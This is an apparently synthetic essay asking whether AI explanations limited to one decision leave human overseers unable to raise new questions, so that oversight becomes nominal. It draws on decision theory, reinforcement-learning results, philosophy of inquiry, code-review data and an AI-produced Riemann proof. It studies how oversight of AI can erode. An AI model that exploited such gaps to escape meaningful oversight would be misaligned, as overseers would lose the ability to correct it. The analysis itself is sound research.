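# Decision-sufficient explanations and the human ability to raise new questions

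## What it means to explain only what a decision depends on

An AI system that advises people usually holds far more information than they have time to read, so some of it has to be left out. One option is to give a decision-sufficient explanation, which contains everything a person needs to choose well in one stated decision and nothing else. For example, a doctor choosing between two drugs would be told about the condition of the patient's kidneys if it favours one of the drugs, but not about an old wrist fracture.

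A decision-sufficient explanation aims only to help someone make a better choice now. Decision theory can state that aim exactly, so *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats an explanation as a signal meant to improve performance on one decision task. People have wanted more than this from explanations of AI, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes: winning acceptance for a system, justifying its individual decisions, exposing faulty reasoning, improving the model, and helping everyone involved learn over the long term. It is unclear what happens to the other purposes when people get only decision-sufficient explanations, and in particular whether they can still notice something that nobody asked them about.

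### The case for short explanations

The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the effort a report requires therefore comes from its readers. In passages reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist (2015), Simon concludes that a manager's information system should reduce the time the manager spends receiving information. *Information and Attention*, a commentary on the essay, highlights Simon's view that a designer should first ask how much information the system lets people withhold from everyone else.

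The best reason for decision-sufficient explanations is that irrelevant facts take attention away from relevant ones. A padded report can do harm even if every sentence in it is true, because the reader may tire before reaching the one that matters.

The control room at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, is a bad case of this. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the plant had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The instruments showed pressure and temperature, but none showed directly that the combination meant the cooling water was turning into steam. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island counted the control room among the causes of the operators' confusion. It also found that, while their training may have been adequate for normal operation, even senior operators did not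 understand the plant deeply enough to deal with the accident.

People also limit how much of an explanation they read, even when designers don't shorten it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict which university students would drop out, and gave most of them an AI suggestion with an explanation. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent under five seconds on the explanation. The 87% figure probably overstates how often people ignored explanations, because the instruction was in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's initial choice. Skimming also did not visibly reduce accuracy. Final choices that took under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with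 66.8% for those that took more than twenty, perhaps because people spent longer on the hard cases. Still, writers of long explanations should expect most of the text to go unread.

Medical studies also support this. In breast cancer care, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared several levels of explanation and found that concise ones limited to relevant information showed the most promise for reducing mental load, while the most detailed version raised mental demand. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) cites work with physicians whose performance was 81–87% with local explanations, which cover a single prediction, and 55% with global ones, which describe how the whole model behaves. Local explanations are much closer to decision-sufficient ones, so we would expect physicians to do better with them on individual cases.

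AI systems that write faster than people can read have strengthened the case for explaining only what a decision depends on, most visibly in software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and much of the engineer's work had become directing and reviewing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools, including autonomous coding agents, raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. The gap is consistent with a bottleneck at the steps people do, such as reading code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as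 the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the 45% figure deserves some caution.

Mathematics offers a more extreme case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's AI, Claude. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes the proof as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, released without a paper that people could read. The checks succeeded and the theorem is true, so a mathematician who only has to decide whether to rely on it needs to know nothing more. But mathematicians also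 hope a proof will teach them things they had not thought to ask about, and knowing only that it is correct doesn't help with that.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) calls for "relevance-based information filtering" to protect users from overload. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write explanations for one particular decision, whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. They first collected 21,263 such judgements from 2,452 volunteers, who were given explanations from ordinary language models and were right 51.3% of the time, close to chance. The researchers used these judgements to build a simulator that estimates *q*, the probability that someone reading a given text and explanation will choose correctly. They then trained their model with a reward of 1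 + log *q*, minus penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model. In a new randomised experiment, readers of the resulting explanations were right an estimated 63.7% of the time, and the explanations beat those from other training methods by 8 to 12%. Training for this decision improved it, but the reward did not measure what readers could do afterwards with a different question.

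### The pump and the river

Suppose the manager of a water utility must decide whether to replace a worn pump at a river intake. A new pump costs $40,000. The old one has a 40% chance of failing this year, and a failure would cost $150,000 in emergency repairs, so the expected loss from keeping it is $60,000. The manager's AI adviser reports the wear and these figures and recommends replacement.

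The AI also has a reading from an upstream monitoring station, where a factory is leaking solvent into the river, but it leaves this out of its explanation. Because a standby pump would keep the water flowing, the same water reaches the same customers whether or not the manager buys a new pump. The contamination therefore adds equal harm to both options, and replacement is still $20,000 better. The reading is irrelevant to the pump decision, so the AI's explanation is decision-sufficient without it.

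A *relevance filter* is whoever or whatever determines which facts reach the decision-maker. Here it is the AI, but it could also be a deputy who edits the manager's briefing, or a rule that pump reports contain only pump data. The manager could also close the intake and draw on a reservoir until the leak stops. Whether to do so is an *unposed decision*: it is open to the manager and it matters, but nobody has raised it and the manager has not thought of it. The manager has never considered the risk of contamination.

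Advice can go wrong in two further ways. A *model error* is a mistake in the AI's picture of the world that makes its advice wrong. If a faulty vibration sensor makes a pump in good condition look worn, the manager will spend $40,000 unnecessarily, even though the explanation included everything the AI thought important. A *filter error* is a mistake about relevance that leaves out something the person needed. If the solvent dissolves the new pump's seals but not the old one's, the upstream reading was relevant to the purchase, and the AI was wrong to omit it.

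Neither error occurs in the original story. The AI had its facts right and told the manager exactly what the pump decision required. The manager made the correct choice about the pump, but the town still drank the solvent, and better advice about the pump would not have prevented that.

In a less tidy example from lending, Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that gives a rejected applicant the 100 most important factors, when it would have been enough to say that $200 more income would secure the loan. This is a good argument for brevity. But they also imagine a bank that tells an applicant which changes in income, job tenure and loan size would have led to approval, and deliberately withholds the fact that being male would also have done so. The applicant can act on the changes the bank disclosed but may never consider a second decision, whether to challenge the bank.

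Omissions are hard for a recipient to notice because the information they do receive can be excellent. Osmani (2026) reports in *The Code Nobody Reads* that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings from an automated code reviewer at Anthropic as incorrect. Yet a retrospective analysis found that automated review would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. These were hard bugs, since human reviewers had already missed them. Even so, an engineer who relied only on the automated findings would have seen almost no false ones while missing most of these bugs.

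### The worry as an argument

The manager is also an *overseer*, a person with the duty and the power to check, stop or change what an AI system does. Oversight is *nominal* when its legal powers and procedures are intact but it no longer changes any outcome that ought to be changed. The worry about decision-sufficient explanations is that they lead there:

1. An explanation sufficient for one decision omits what other decisions need.
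2. Raising a new question draws on what was omitted.
3. Nothing else reliably supplies it.
4. Oversight needs people who can raise new questions.
5. So oversight can become nominal while its powers stay intact.

Premise 1 would be false if the facts that settle one decision generally settled the other important decisions too. Pump wear is irrelevant to whether to close the intake, but a single story cannot show how common such cases are.

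Premise 2 would be false if people could use general knowledge to come up with new questions, without the facts that the explanation left out. This is a serious possibility. A manager who knows that factories sometimes leak into rivers can ask for the upstream readings without having heard of this leak. The manager is drawing on *broad understanding*, a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, which people can apply to questions not yet asked. The premise holds only if narrow explanations fail to build this understanding or let people lose it.

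Premise 3 would be false if some other source, such as colleagues, inspectors, customers' complaints or the AI itself, dependably brought up what the explanation omitted. Code review gives some idea of what such a source would have to replace. Osmani recalls a 2013 study at Microsoft in which developers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing each other's code. But only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified concerned defects. The rest taught, shared context, suggested better approaches or kept up team norms. The comments don't show what anyone remembered, but they suggest that reading colleagues' work spread a good deal of knowledge that no particular decision had required.

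Premise 4 would be false if overseers could do their whole job by answering questions set by others, such as those on a fixed checklist. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give a reason to doubt that they could. Developers build AI agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or every way it might fail. They also argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that long use of AI wears down the skills an overseer needs.

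The conclusion is only that oversight *can* become nominal. Laws such as the EU's AI Act call for overseers who can intervene in a system and override it. The manager has powers of that kind and can refuse the pump, demand more data or shut the intake. An auditor who checked the pump decision would find a sound recommendation and a properly informed approval.

Sending the manager everything would not solve the problem because, as Simon described, information takes attention to process. The upstream reading would arrive among hundreds of others, most of which do not matter, and the manager could still easily miss it.

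## Sufficient for one decision, not for the next

The first premise of the argument is that an explanation sufficient for one decision omits what other decisions need. Testing this premise requires an exact account of what a decision needs. In decision theory, a decision problem has three parts: the *states* the world might be in, the *acts* open to someone, and a *payoff* for each act in each state. A *partition* divides the states into groups that a person can tell apart. If the manager of the water utility knows only whether the pump is worn, the manager's partition has two groups, the states with a worn pump and the states with a sound one.

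A partition is sufficient for a decision if every group in it has an act that is best in all of that group's states. Someone who knows the group can then pick the best act without knowing which of its states is the real one or how likely each is. Many partitions may be sufficient, and the coarsest, which has the fewest groups, gives the least detail. There can be more than one coarsest partition if two acts tie for best in some state. A decision-sufficient explanation tells a person only which group of the coarsest sufficient partition contains the real state.

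### Two facts about the water supply

In this example, whether the pump is worn is independent of whether the river is contaminated, so learning one does not change the probability of the other. The price of a new pump, the repair bill and a worn pump's chance of failing are the same as before. A sound pump has a 4% chance of failing, so the expected cost of keeping it is $6,000. *H* is the harm that contaminated water does to the town while the intake is open.

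| Pump | Water | Cost of replacing | Cost of keeping | Best for the pump | Best for the intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | Clean | $40,000 | $60,000 | Replace | Leave open |
| Worn | Contaminated | $40,000 + *H* | $60,000 + *H* | Replace | Close |
| Sound | Clean | $40,000 | $6,000 | Keep | Leave open |
| Sound | Contaminated | $40,000 + *H* | $6,000 + *H* | Keep | Close |

The pump decision divides the four states into two groups, the top two rows and the bottom two. The intake decision divides them differently, into the two rows with clean water and the two with contaminated water. Knowing the pump group doesn't help with the intake, because each pump group contains one state in which the intake should stay open and one in which it should close. A manager who has to get both decisions right needs to tell all four states apart.

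If each of *n* decisions depends on a different, independent yes-or-no fact, there are 2ⁿ possible states. Each decision requires one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, while all of them together require *n* bits. With 20 facts, there are 1,048,576 states. An explanation written for the first decision rules out half of them, but its reader learns nothing about the other 19 facts.

Even this count leaves out decisions that depend on combinations of facts. There are seven ways to split four states into two groups, and the pump report covers only one of them. Another applies if the solvent dissolves the new pump's seals, since replacement is then best only if the pump is worn and the water is clean. Reporting wear alone is then a filter error, because it tells the manager which group the state belongs to in a partition that doesn't match the decision.

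The idea that a decision should determine how finely one describes the world goes back at least to the economist Jacob Marschak's *The Payoff-Relevant Description of States and Acts* (1963). In *Economics of Information Systems* (1969), Marschak merges two states if every act has the same payoff in both, and points out that things equivalent for one purpose may differ for another. Moving a gallon of whiskey 100 miles costs the same as moving a gallon of gasoline, so a haulier estimating costs can treat them as the same, but the customer needs to distinguish them. In *Modeling Information* (2017), Christensen and Demski say that a purist would start from a single full list of states and, for each decision problem, group them wherever finer distinctions don't matter.

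Marschak's rule for merging states is stricter than the definition above. When the pump is worn, contamination makes both acts worse by *H*, so the rule keeps the clean and contaminated states separate even though the best act is the same in both. The states merge only if one counts *regrets*, the losses from not taking the best act, because keeping a worn pump causes a regret of $20,000 whether or not the water is clean. An adviser who had to report how well each option would turn out would have mentioned the solvent. The AI didn't mention it because it had to report only which option was better.

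Counting bits also doesn't show how much an omission matters. In *Efficient Choice of Information Services* (1968), Marschak imagines a perfectly reliable forecaster who offers to reveal either whether it will rain a year from now or whether Marschak's entire fortune will be lost by then. Each event has a 50% chance, so each answer carries exactly one bit, and the forecaster charges $1,000 for either, but nobody would be indifferent between them. The bit missing from the pump report could likewise matter far more than the bit in it.

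### Information that serves every decision

Statisticians use "sufficient" in a more demanding sense. Ronald Fisher called a summary of some data sufficient for an unknown quantity if the rest of the data added no information about that quantity. When someone tosses a coin 100 times, the number of heads is sufficient for the coin's bias, and the order of the tosses adds nothing. The number of heads is therefore enough for every decision that depends on the bias. For a single even-money bet on the next toss, a person with no prior reason to favour either side needs to know only whether heads came up more often than tails.

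The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision, whatever the user's payoffs and prior probabilities. By Blackwell's theorem, as Marschak sets it out, this holds exactly when one could produce the second source by *garbling* the first, which means passing its signals through a random device that does not depend on the true state.

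Marschak's own illustration, in *Economics of Inquiring, Communicating, Deciding* (1968), is a traveller who must choose a barometer to help decide whether to fly to an appointment on Saturday. The first barometer shows high pressure before 80% of good days and low pressure before 80% of dangerous ones. For the second, both figures are 60%. Everyone should prefer the first, since reversing its readings at random one time in three would make it equivalent to the second. A third barometer always shows high pressure before good days, but shows low pressure before only half of the dangerous ones. Whether it is better than the first depends on the traveller. If the chance of dangerous weather is 10%, the first is better for a traveller who considers missing the appointment less than one-seventh as bad as death, and the third is better for one who considers it worse than that.

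Partitions are sources without noise. Marschak shows that one such source is at least as good as another for everyone exactly when its partition is the same or finer. (The economists Green and Stokey also represent noisy sources by partitions, using an enlarged set of possibilities.) Neither the pump partition nor the intake partition is finer than the other, so Blackwell's ordering does not rank them. The four-state report is finer than both, so it is at least as good for every decision. Marschak adds that extra detail does no harm if it uses no resources, because the user can ignore it. Simon's main complaint was that detail does use a resource, the reader's attention.

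A decision-sufficient explanation is worth as much as the full report for one decision, but it may be worth less than the report for another. Marschak calls information useless to a user if it is worth no more to them than no information, and notes that useless information need not be empty. The upstream reading is useless in this sense to a manager deciding only about the pump.

### Models that are right about enough

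Research on AI agents explains more generally how the knowledge required grows with the number of uses for it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions bring reward. Some agents also learn a *model*, which predicts the reward and the next state after each action. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what its planning will use. The case for decision-sufficient explanations is similar, except that the limited resource is a person's attention rather than an agent's memory and computation.

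Their definition relies on a standard step in planning, the Bellman update. It starts from a function *v* that assigns a value to each state and a *policy* π, a rule for choosing actions. The update gives each state *s* a new value:

T<sub>π</sub>*v*(*s*) = the expected value of *r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S*′)

Here *A* is the action the policy picks, *r* is the reward, *S*′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions will do equally well with either model, even if the models differ in every other way.

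Each added policy or function is another test for a model to pass, so the set of acceptable models shrinks or stays the same. If the tests include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model passes. A new test can eliminate models only if it is independent of the old ones. For example, adding a function that is a weighted sum of functions already tested eliminates no models.

Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast the set of acceptable models shrinks when the agent already knows the rewards. With |*S*| states, |*A*| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions, the set has dimension at most |*S*|(|*S*||*A*| − *mk*). The dimension is roughly the number of separate quantities in the model that could still be wrong. In a world with four states, two actions and two independent policies, the bound is 24 for one function, 16 for two, 8 for three and 0 for four, which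 leaves only the true model.

Even unlimited practice at one kind of task can leave a great deal undetermined. A sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), fixes the reward and requires only that a model give the correct long-run value of each policy. Many models pass this test even if it covers every policy, and all of them are good enough to find an optimal policy. They can still be arbitrarily wrong about features that never affect the reward, such as the background of an image. By analogy, a manager whose only goal was to keep pump costs down could make perfect pump decisions for decades with completely false beliefs about the river.

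### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume a finite environment whose probabilities do not change over time and in which some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, observes the state fully and does not randomise. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

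Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Under these assumptions, anyone who can see what the agent does when given different goals can compute an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, a researcher estimates how often an action leads to a breakdown by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Each goal is to begin with button *a* and then see at most *k* breakdowns in a fixed number of trials, or to begin with button *b* and then see more than *k*. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome, so it presses *b* when *k* is very low and switches to *a* as *k* rises. The value of *k* at which it switches, divided by the number of trials, is close to the true probability of a breakdown.

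For an event with a probability of 40% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7.3 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and about 2.3 points at depth 1,001. For rare events, which presumably include a solvent leak, the error can be large relative to the probability. If the probability is 0.1%, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may not have to learn unlikely transitions at all.

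They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model. The manager who approves or rejects one recommendation at a time may be more like this agent than the general one.

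Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may now randomise, provided that δ is below one half. At one half the argument breaks down, because an agent could toss a coin at every dilemma and still do well enough. The new error bound is

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*)*L* / *n* ) + 2*L*/(3*n*) + 1/*n*, where *L* = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

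and it requires competence at goals of depth 2*n* + 1. For the 40% event and δ = 0.1, the guarantee at depth 201 is about 7.8 points, compared with 5.2 under the original theorem, so allowing randomness makes it weaker. Like the original bound, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as *n* grows.

Cifuentes also needs fewer goals. In the original proof, each side of a dilemma combines a vast number of possible sequences of outcomes. For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes uses only two sequences, such as an event happening several times in a row or failing to happen several times in a row. The error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

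In the extension to agents that see only part of their environment, the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying probabilities. If every state looked the same, it would not need to know anything about those probabilities. Likewise, if the water utility manager's targets are figures in pump reports, the manager can meet all of them and remain ignorant of the river.

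### From agents to overseers

The theorems concern an agent that acts, whereas most overseers ask questions and approve what someone else does. They therefore do not show that an overseer responsible for many decisions must also have a model of the world. The manager and the AI together might achieve every goal they are given while the entire model is in the AI. An auditor who never operates anything has no policy from which a researcher could recover a model.

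They apply more directly to an overseer who overrides the AI and takes over, because that person becomes the agent. If the goals are then varied and take many steps to reach, having read pump reports will be poor preparation.

But in ordinary times the overseer is more like the researcher in the proof, who starts out knowing none of the probabilities and learns them by giving a competent agent well-chosen dilemmas. This is encouraging, because it suggests that people can be ignorant of many facts and still get them from an AI by asking.

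The researcher does have one large advantage, a complete list of the states and actions. The dilemmas refer to these, so nobody could write the dilemmas without the list. A manager who doesn't know that contamination is possible can't ask about it. So the theorems support premise 1 for anyone who has to act on many goals alone, but they assume what premise 2 is about. They start from a list of possibilities and a supply of goals, and do not explain where an overseer would get either.

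### Correlated facts and families of decisions

The calculation with *n* facts assumed that the facts were independent, but real facts are often correlated. Suppose the solvent also corrodes the old pump. The river is contaminated 10% of the time, and the pump is worn in 80% of those cases but in only 20% of the others. Learning that the pump is worn then raises the probability of contamination from 10% to about 31%, and learning that it is sound lowers it to about 3%. The pump report is therefore informative about the intake, although nobody wrote it for that purpose. If the correlation were perfect, the two partitions would coincide, and premise 1 would be false for this pair of decisions.

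Short of that, the pump report does not settle whether to close the intake. The water is still clean in about 69% of the cases with a worn pump, so closing the intake every time would often be a mistake. But sending a sample to a laboratory is cheap, and a 31% chance of solvent in the drinking water would surely justify it. The manager has to infer this risk from the worn pump, which requires knowing that solvents corrode pumps and thinking of contamination in the first place. Correlation therefore helps most when the reader already has some broad understanding. A reader without it will learn only that the pump is worn.

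A second objection is that one explanation can serve many decisions. The coarsest partition sufficient for a family of decisions separates two states whenever some decision in the family requires it. The resulting explanation can still be short. For example, if a hundred decisions all depend on the same five yes-or-no facts, five bits are enough for all of them. The results on agents also support this objection. A value function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds no new requirement, and the proof by Richens and colleagues requires competence at only a small set of well-chosen goals. Developers could also train for this by adding rewards for other decisions to the single-decision reward that Shu and colleagues used.

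This is probably the best practical answer to premise 1, and it would have saved the town in the example if the family had included a decision about the intake. But when the decisions depend on many independent facts, the explanation grows towards the length of the full report, which nobody has time to read. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the family, and a list of decisions cannot include one that nobody has thought of. A description might do better. The utility could ask its AI for whatever is relevant to keeping the town's water safe and affordable, which covers the intake even if no one at the utility has considered closing it. The AI would then have to work out which decisions fit the description, and if it missed one, the manager could not tell from the explanation.

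## Broad understanding and what it takes to ask a question

The argument's second premise is that people draw on what a decision-sufficient explanation omits when they raise a new question. But a manager with enough broad understanding might ask about the river without seeing the upstream reading. The premise's strength therefore depends on how much understanding that takes and whether people can get it from explanations written for other purposes.

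### Knowing an answer and understanding it

A manager who has read the pump report knows the right decision and the reason for it, which is that the pump is worn. Some philosophers think that understanding requires more. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills lists what people can do when they understand why something is true. If *p* is the truth and *q* is the reason for it, they can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
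- explain why *p* in their own words;
- infer *p* from *q*;
- infer *p*′ from *q*′, which are similar to *p* and *q* but not the same;
- give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*;
- give *q*′ as the explanation when told that *p*′.

A manager could gain most of the listed abilities involving *p* and *q* by studying the pump report. Those involving *p*′ and *q*′ are harder to gain from it, because they concern cases the report doesn't cover.

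James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), ties explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The pump report lets the manager answer some of these questions. From the costs it gives, the manager can work out that replacing a worn pump would not be worthwhile if its chance of failing were below about 27%. But the manager can't use the report to work out what would happen to the town if a factory upstream changed its solvents, and so may understand the pump well without understanding the river at all.

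Woodward is concerned with the questions a person can answer, whereas premise 2 is about the questions they can ask. The two are connected because anyone who knows that the town's water depends on what factories discharge has a reason to find out what they are discharging.

If an AI could give people this kind of understanding just by telling them things, a few extra sentences in each report might be enough. Hills doubts that telling them is enough, because someone can learn from testimony that *q* is the reason for *p* and still be unable to handle *p*′. Paulina Sliwa, in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), argues that understanding is a form of knowledge, in which case people should be able to gain it from testimony as they do other knowledge. Kenneth Boyd, in *Testifying Understanding* (2017), defends the more limited claim that people can acquire some easy kinds of understanding from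 testimony.

Whether an explanation leads to new questions seems to depend largely on the listener. Suppose the AI adds that sand in the river wore out the pump. An experienced engineer will immediately think of the valves and filters that the same sand passes through, while a manager who came from accounting may only be able to repeat the sentence. The engineer already had most of the understanding needed to use the explanation.

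### A theorem that is true but not yet understood

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a hard case for anyone who thinks that a reliable answer is enough. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from the usual estimate. The computer check showed that the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can do a lot with that fact alone, because many published theorems assumed the hypothesis and now hold without the assumption.

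In Beijing Daily's *167年难题迎来形式化验证 人类能否真正读懂它* (2026), the mathematician Artan Sheshmani says that knowing a theorem is true lets people use its conclusion, while understanding why it is true lets them try the same method on unsolved problems. Sheshmani wants to know which principle makes the hypothesis true and where else that principle applies.

Mathematicians can ask a version of Woodward's questions. A theorem could not have been false, but they can change its subject and see where the proof breaks. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found a function that shares an important symmetry with the zeta function but has zeros off the line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore use something that their function lacks. A person who knows only that the computer check succeeded can work this out, but can't say which step of the proof would fail for their function. Someone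 who understood the proof could, and might then ask which other functions that step works for.

Part of the difficulty is length. Landymore reports that Alpöge, who produced the proof with Claude, first said a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke and said the real length was 60,000. According to Sheshmani, the text begins with a long explanation that a real number other than one half must be either larger or smaller than one half. The central idea may be much simpler than the text around it. Deng Yu, a Fields Medalist, told Beijing Daily that readability mattered more than page count, and expected a version that people could just about read to appear soon.

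William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether this one was correct.

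Thurston's own career provides better evidence about new questions. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, although he believed that many interesting and approachable questions remained. He came to think that his colleagues had wanted to understand the subject themselves more than they wanted theorems to apply. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and many others became able to work on the subject. This is one person's recollection, and some mathematicians may have left foliations to avoid competing with him. Still, the field gained many correct answers while fewer people stayed to ask questions.

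AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute will withhold its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the most classical and compelling of its prize problems.

All this supports the view that an answer can be certain and still leave out what people need for further work. But it also raises a difficulty for premise 2, because mathematicians noticed the gap at once. Within days they were asking what the key idea was and whether it would work elsewhere, and the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau asked which direction mathematics should now take. They could ask for what was missing without having understood the proof, because they already had a broad understanding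 of primes, zeta functions and proofs in general.

### What a question takes for granted

*The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning* (Petrie, 1981) takes up an argument from Plato's *Meno* that nobody can inquire into anything. People don't need to inquire into what they already know, and they can't inquire into what they don't know, because they don't know what they are looking for. The argument fails if a person can know enough about something to look for it without knowing the answer. For example, a manager can know what contamination is without knowing whether the river is contaminated.

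Many philosophers hold that one should not inquire into a question while knowing its complete answer (the ignorance norm). In *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, Willard-Kyle adds that one should inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true answer (the knowledge norm).

This condition is about *presuppositions*, the things that must be true for a question to have an answer. "Who committed the murder?" presupposes that there was a murder, and a detective who has no evidence of one should not yet be wondering who did it. "Why does the sun set in the east?" has a false presupposition, so nobody can answer it correctly. Willard-Kyle finds it odd to say that such questions are bad only because we know they are defective, since an acceptable inquiry would then become unacceptable just because the inquirer learned what kind of question it was.

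The more contentious cases are questions that may be sound. Suppose you have no idea how large the four inner planets are and ask whether Earth or Mars is the largest of them. Earth is, so the question has a true answer. But for all you knew, it could have been Venus, and Willard-Kyle thinks you had no right to ask. This seems too strict for an overseer, who will often have to follow a hunch. Even if the norm is right, it only covers when people should ask, and people who break it can still ask and sometimes learn something important.

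The norm is more useful as a guide to the order of questions. "What is the factory leaking into the river?" presupposes a leak that the manager has not heard of, whereas "Is the river clean?" presupposes very little, because the true answer may be yes or no. If the answer is no, the manager can then ask what is in the water, where it came from and how long to keep the intake closed. Each answer supplies what the next question presupposes, so a person who asks a good first question can get much of the rest from the AI.

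A standard theory that Willard-Kyle describes makes the first step more exact. It treats a question as a partition, which divides the possible states of the world into groups. A complete answer identifies the group that contains the actual state. For example, asking which of three people were at a party, if any, divides the possibilities into eight groups. The pump report left out the partition for "Is the river clean?" To ask that question, the manager doesn't need to know which group contains the actual state, but does have to think of dividing the possibilities that way.

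Willard-Kyle discusses one undemanding view on which curiosity requires only that people can conceive of everything their questions are about. People cannot always do even this. Sylvain Bromberger, whose essays appear in *On What We Know We Don't Know* (1992), distinguished two ways of being unable to answer a question. In a *p-predicament*, a person thinks the question has a right answer but has decisive objections to every answer they can think of. In a *b-predicament*, the right answer is beyond anything the person can conceive or state.

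A chemist in 1750 had no concept of oxygen. The chemist could ask why some metals gain weight when heated in air, but could not answer, and could not ask how much oxygen the heated metal contained. Being unable to answer the first question was at least a sign that something was missing, but nothing drew attention to the absence of the second. The manager of the utility, by contrast, has every concept needed to ask the river question. The manager's problem is unawareness, because the possibility of contamination has not come to mind.

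People also need a reason to ask someone else. Graesser and Person (1994), in *Question Asking During Tutoring*, list nine conditions for a genuine request for information, which they take from van der Meij. Among other things, the asker must believe that an answer exists, that the other person knows it, that asking is worth the trouble, and that the answer won't come without asking. A manager who trusts the AI to mention anything important about the water does not meet the last of these conditions. The better the relevance filter has worked, the less reason the manager has to ask what it left out.

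### Who asks questions, and how good they are

Naomi Miyake and Donald Norman noticed that at a computing seminar for beginners, the beginners asked few questions and the experienced programmers eventually dominated the discussion. They suspected that people ask the most questions when new material is just beyond what they know. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (1978), they tested this on 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors.

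Half of the students first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands in one text editor. All the students then read a manual for a different editor and said aloud any questions that came to mind, which the experimenter never answered. Half of the trained students and half of the untrained students got an easy manual, which began with concrete examples, and the rest got a hard one, which was more technical and began with abstract ideas.

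With the easy manual, novices asked about an average of 15.1 concepts, while trained students asked about only 5.9. With the hard manual, trained students asked about more concepts than novices did, 15.3 compared with 12.5. Miyake and Norman concluded that knowing too little hinders people in asking questions as much as knowing too much does.

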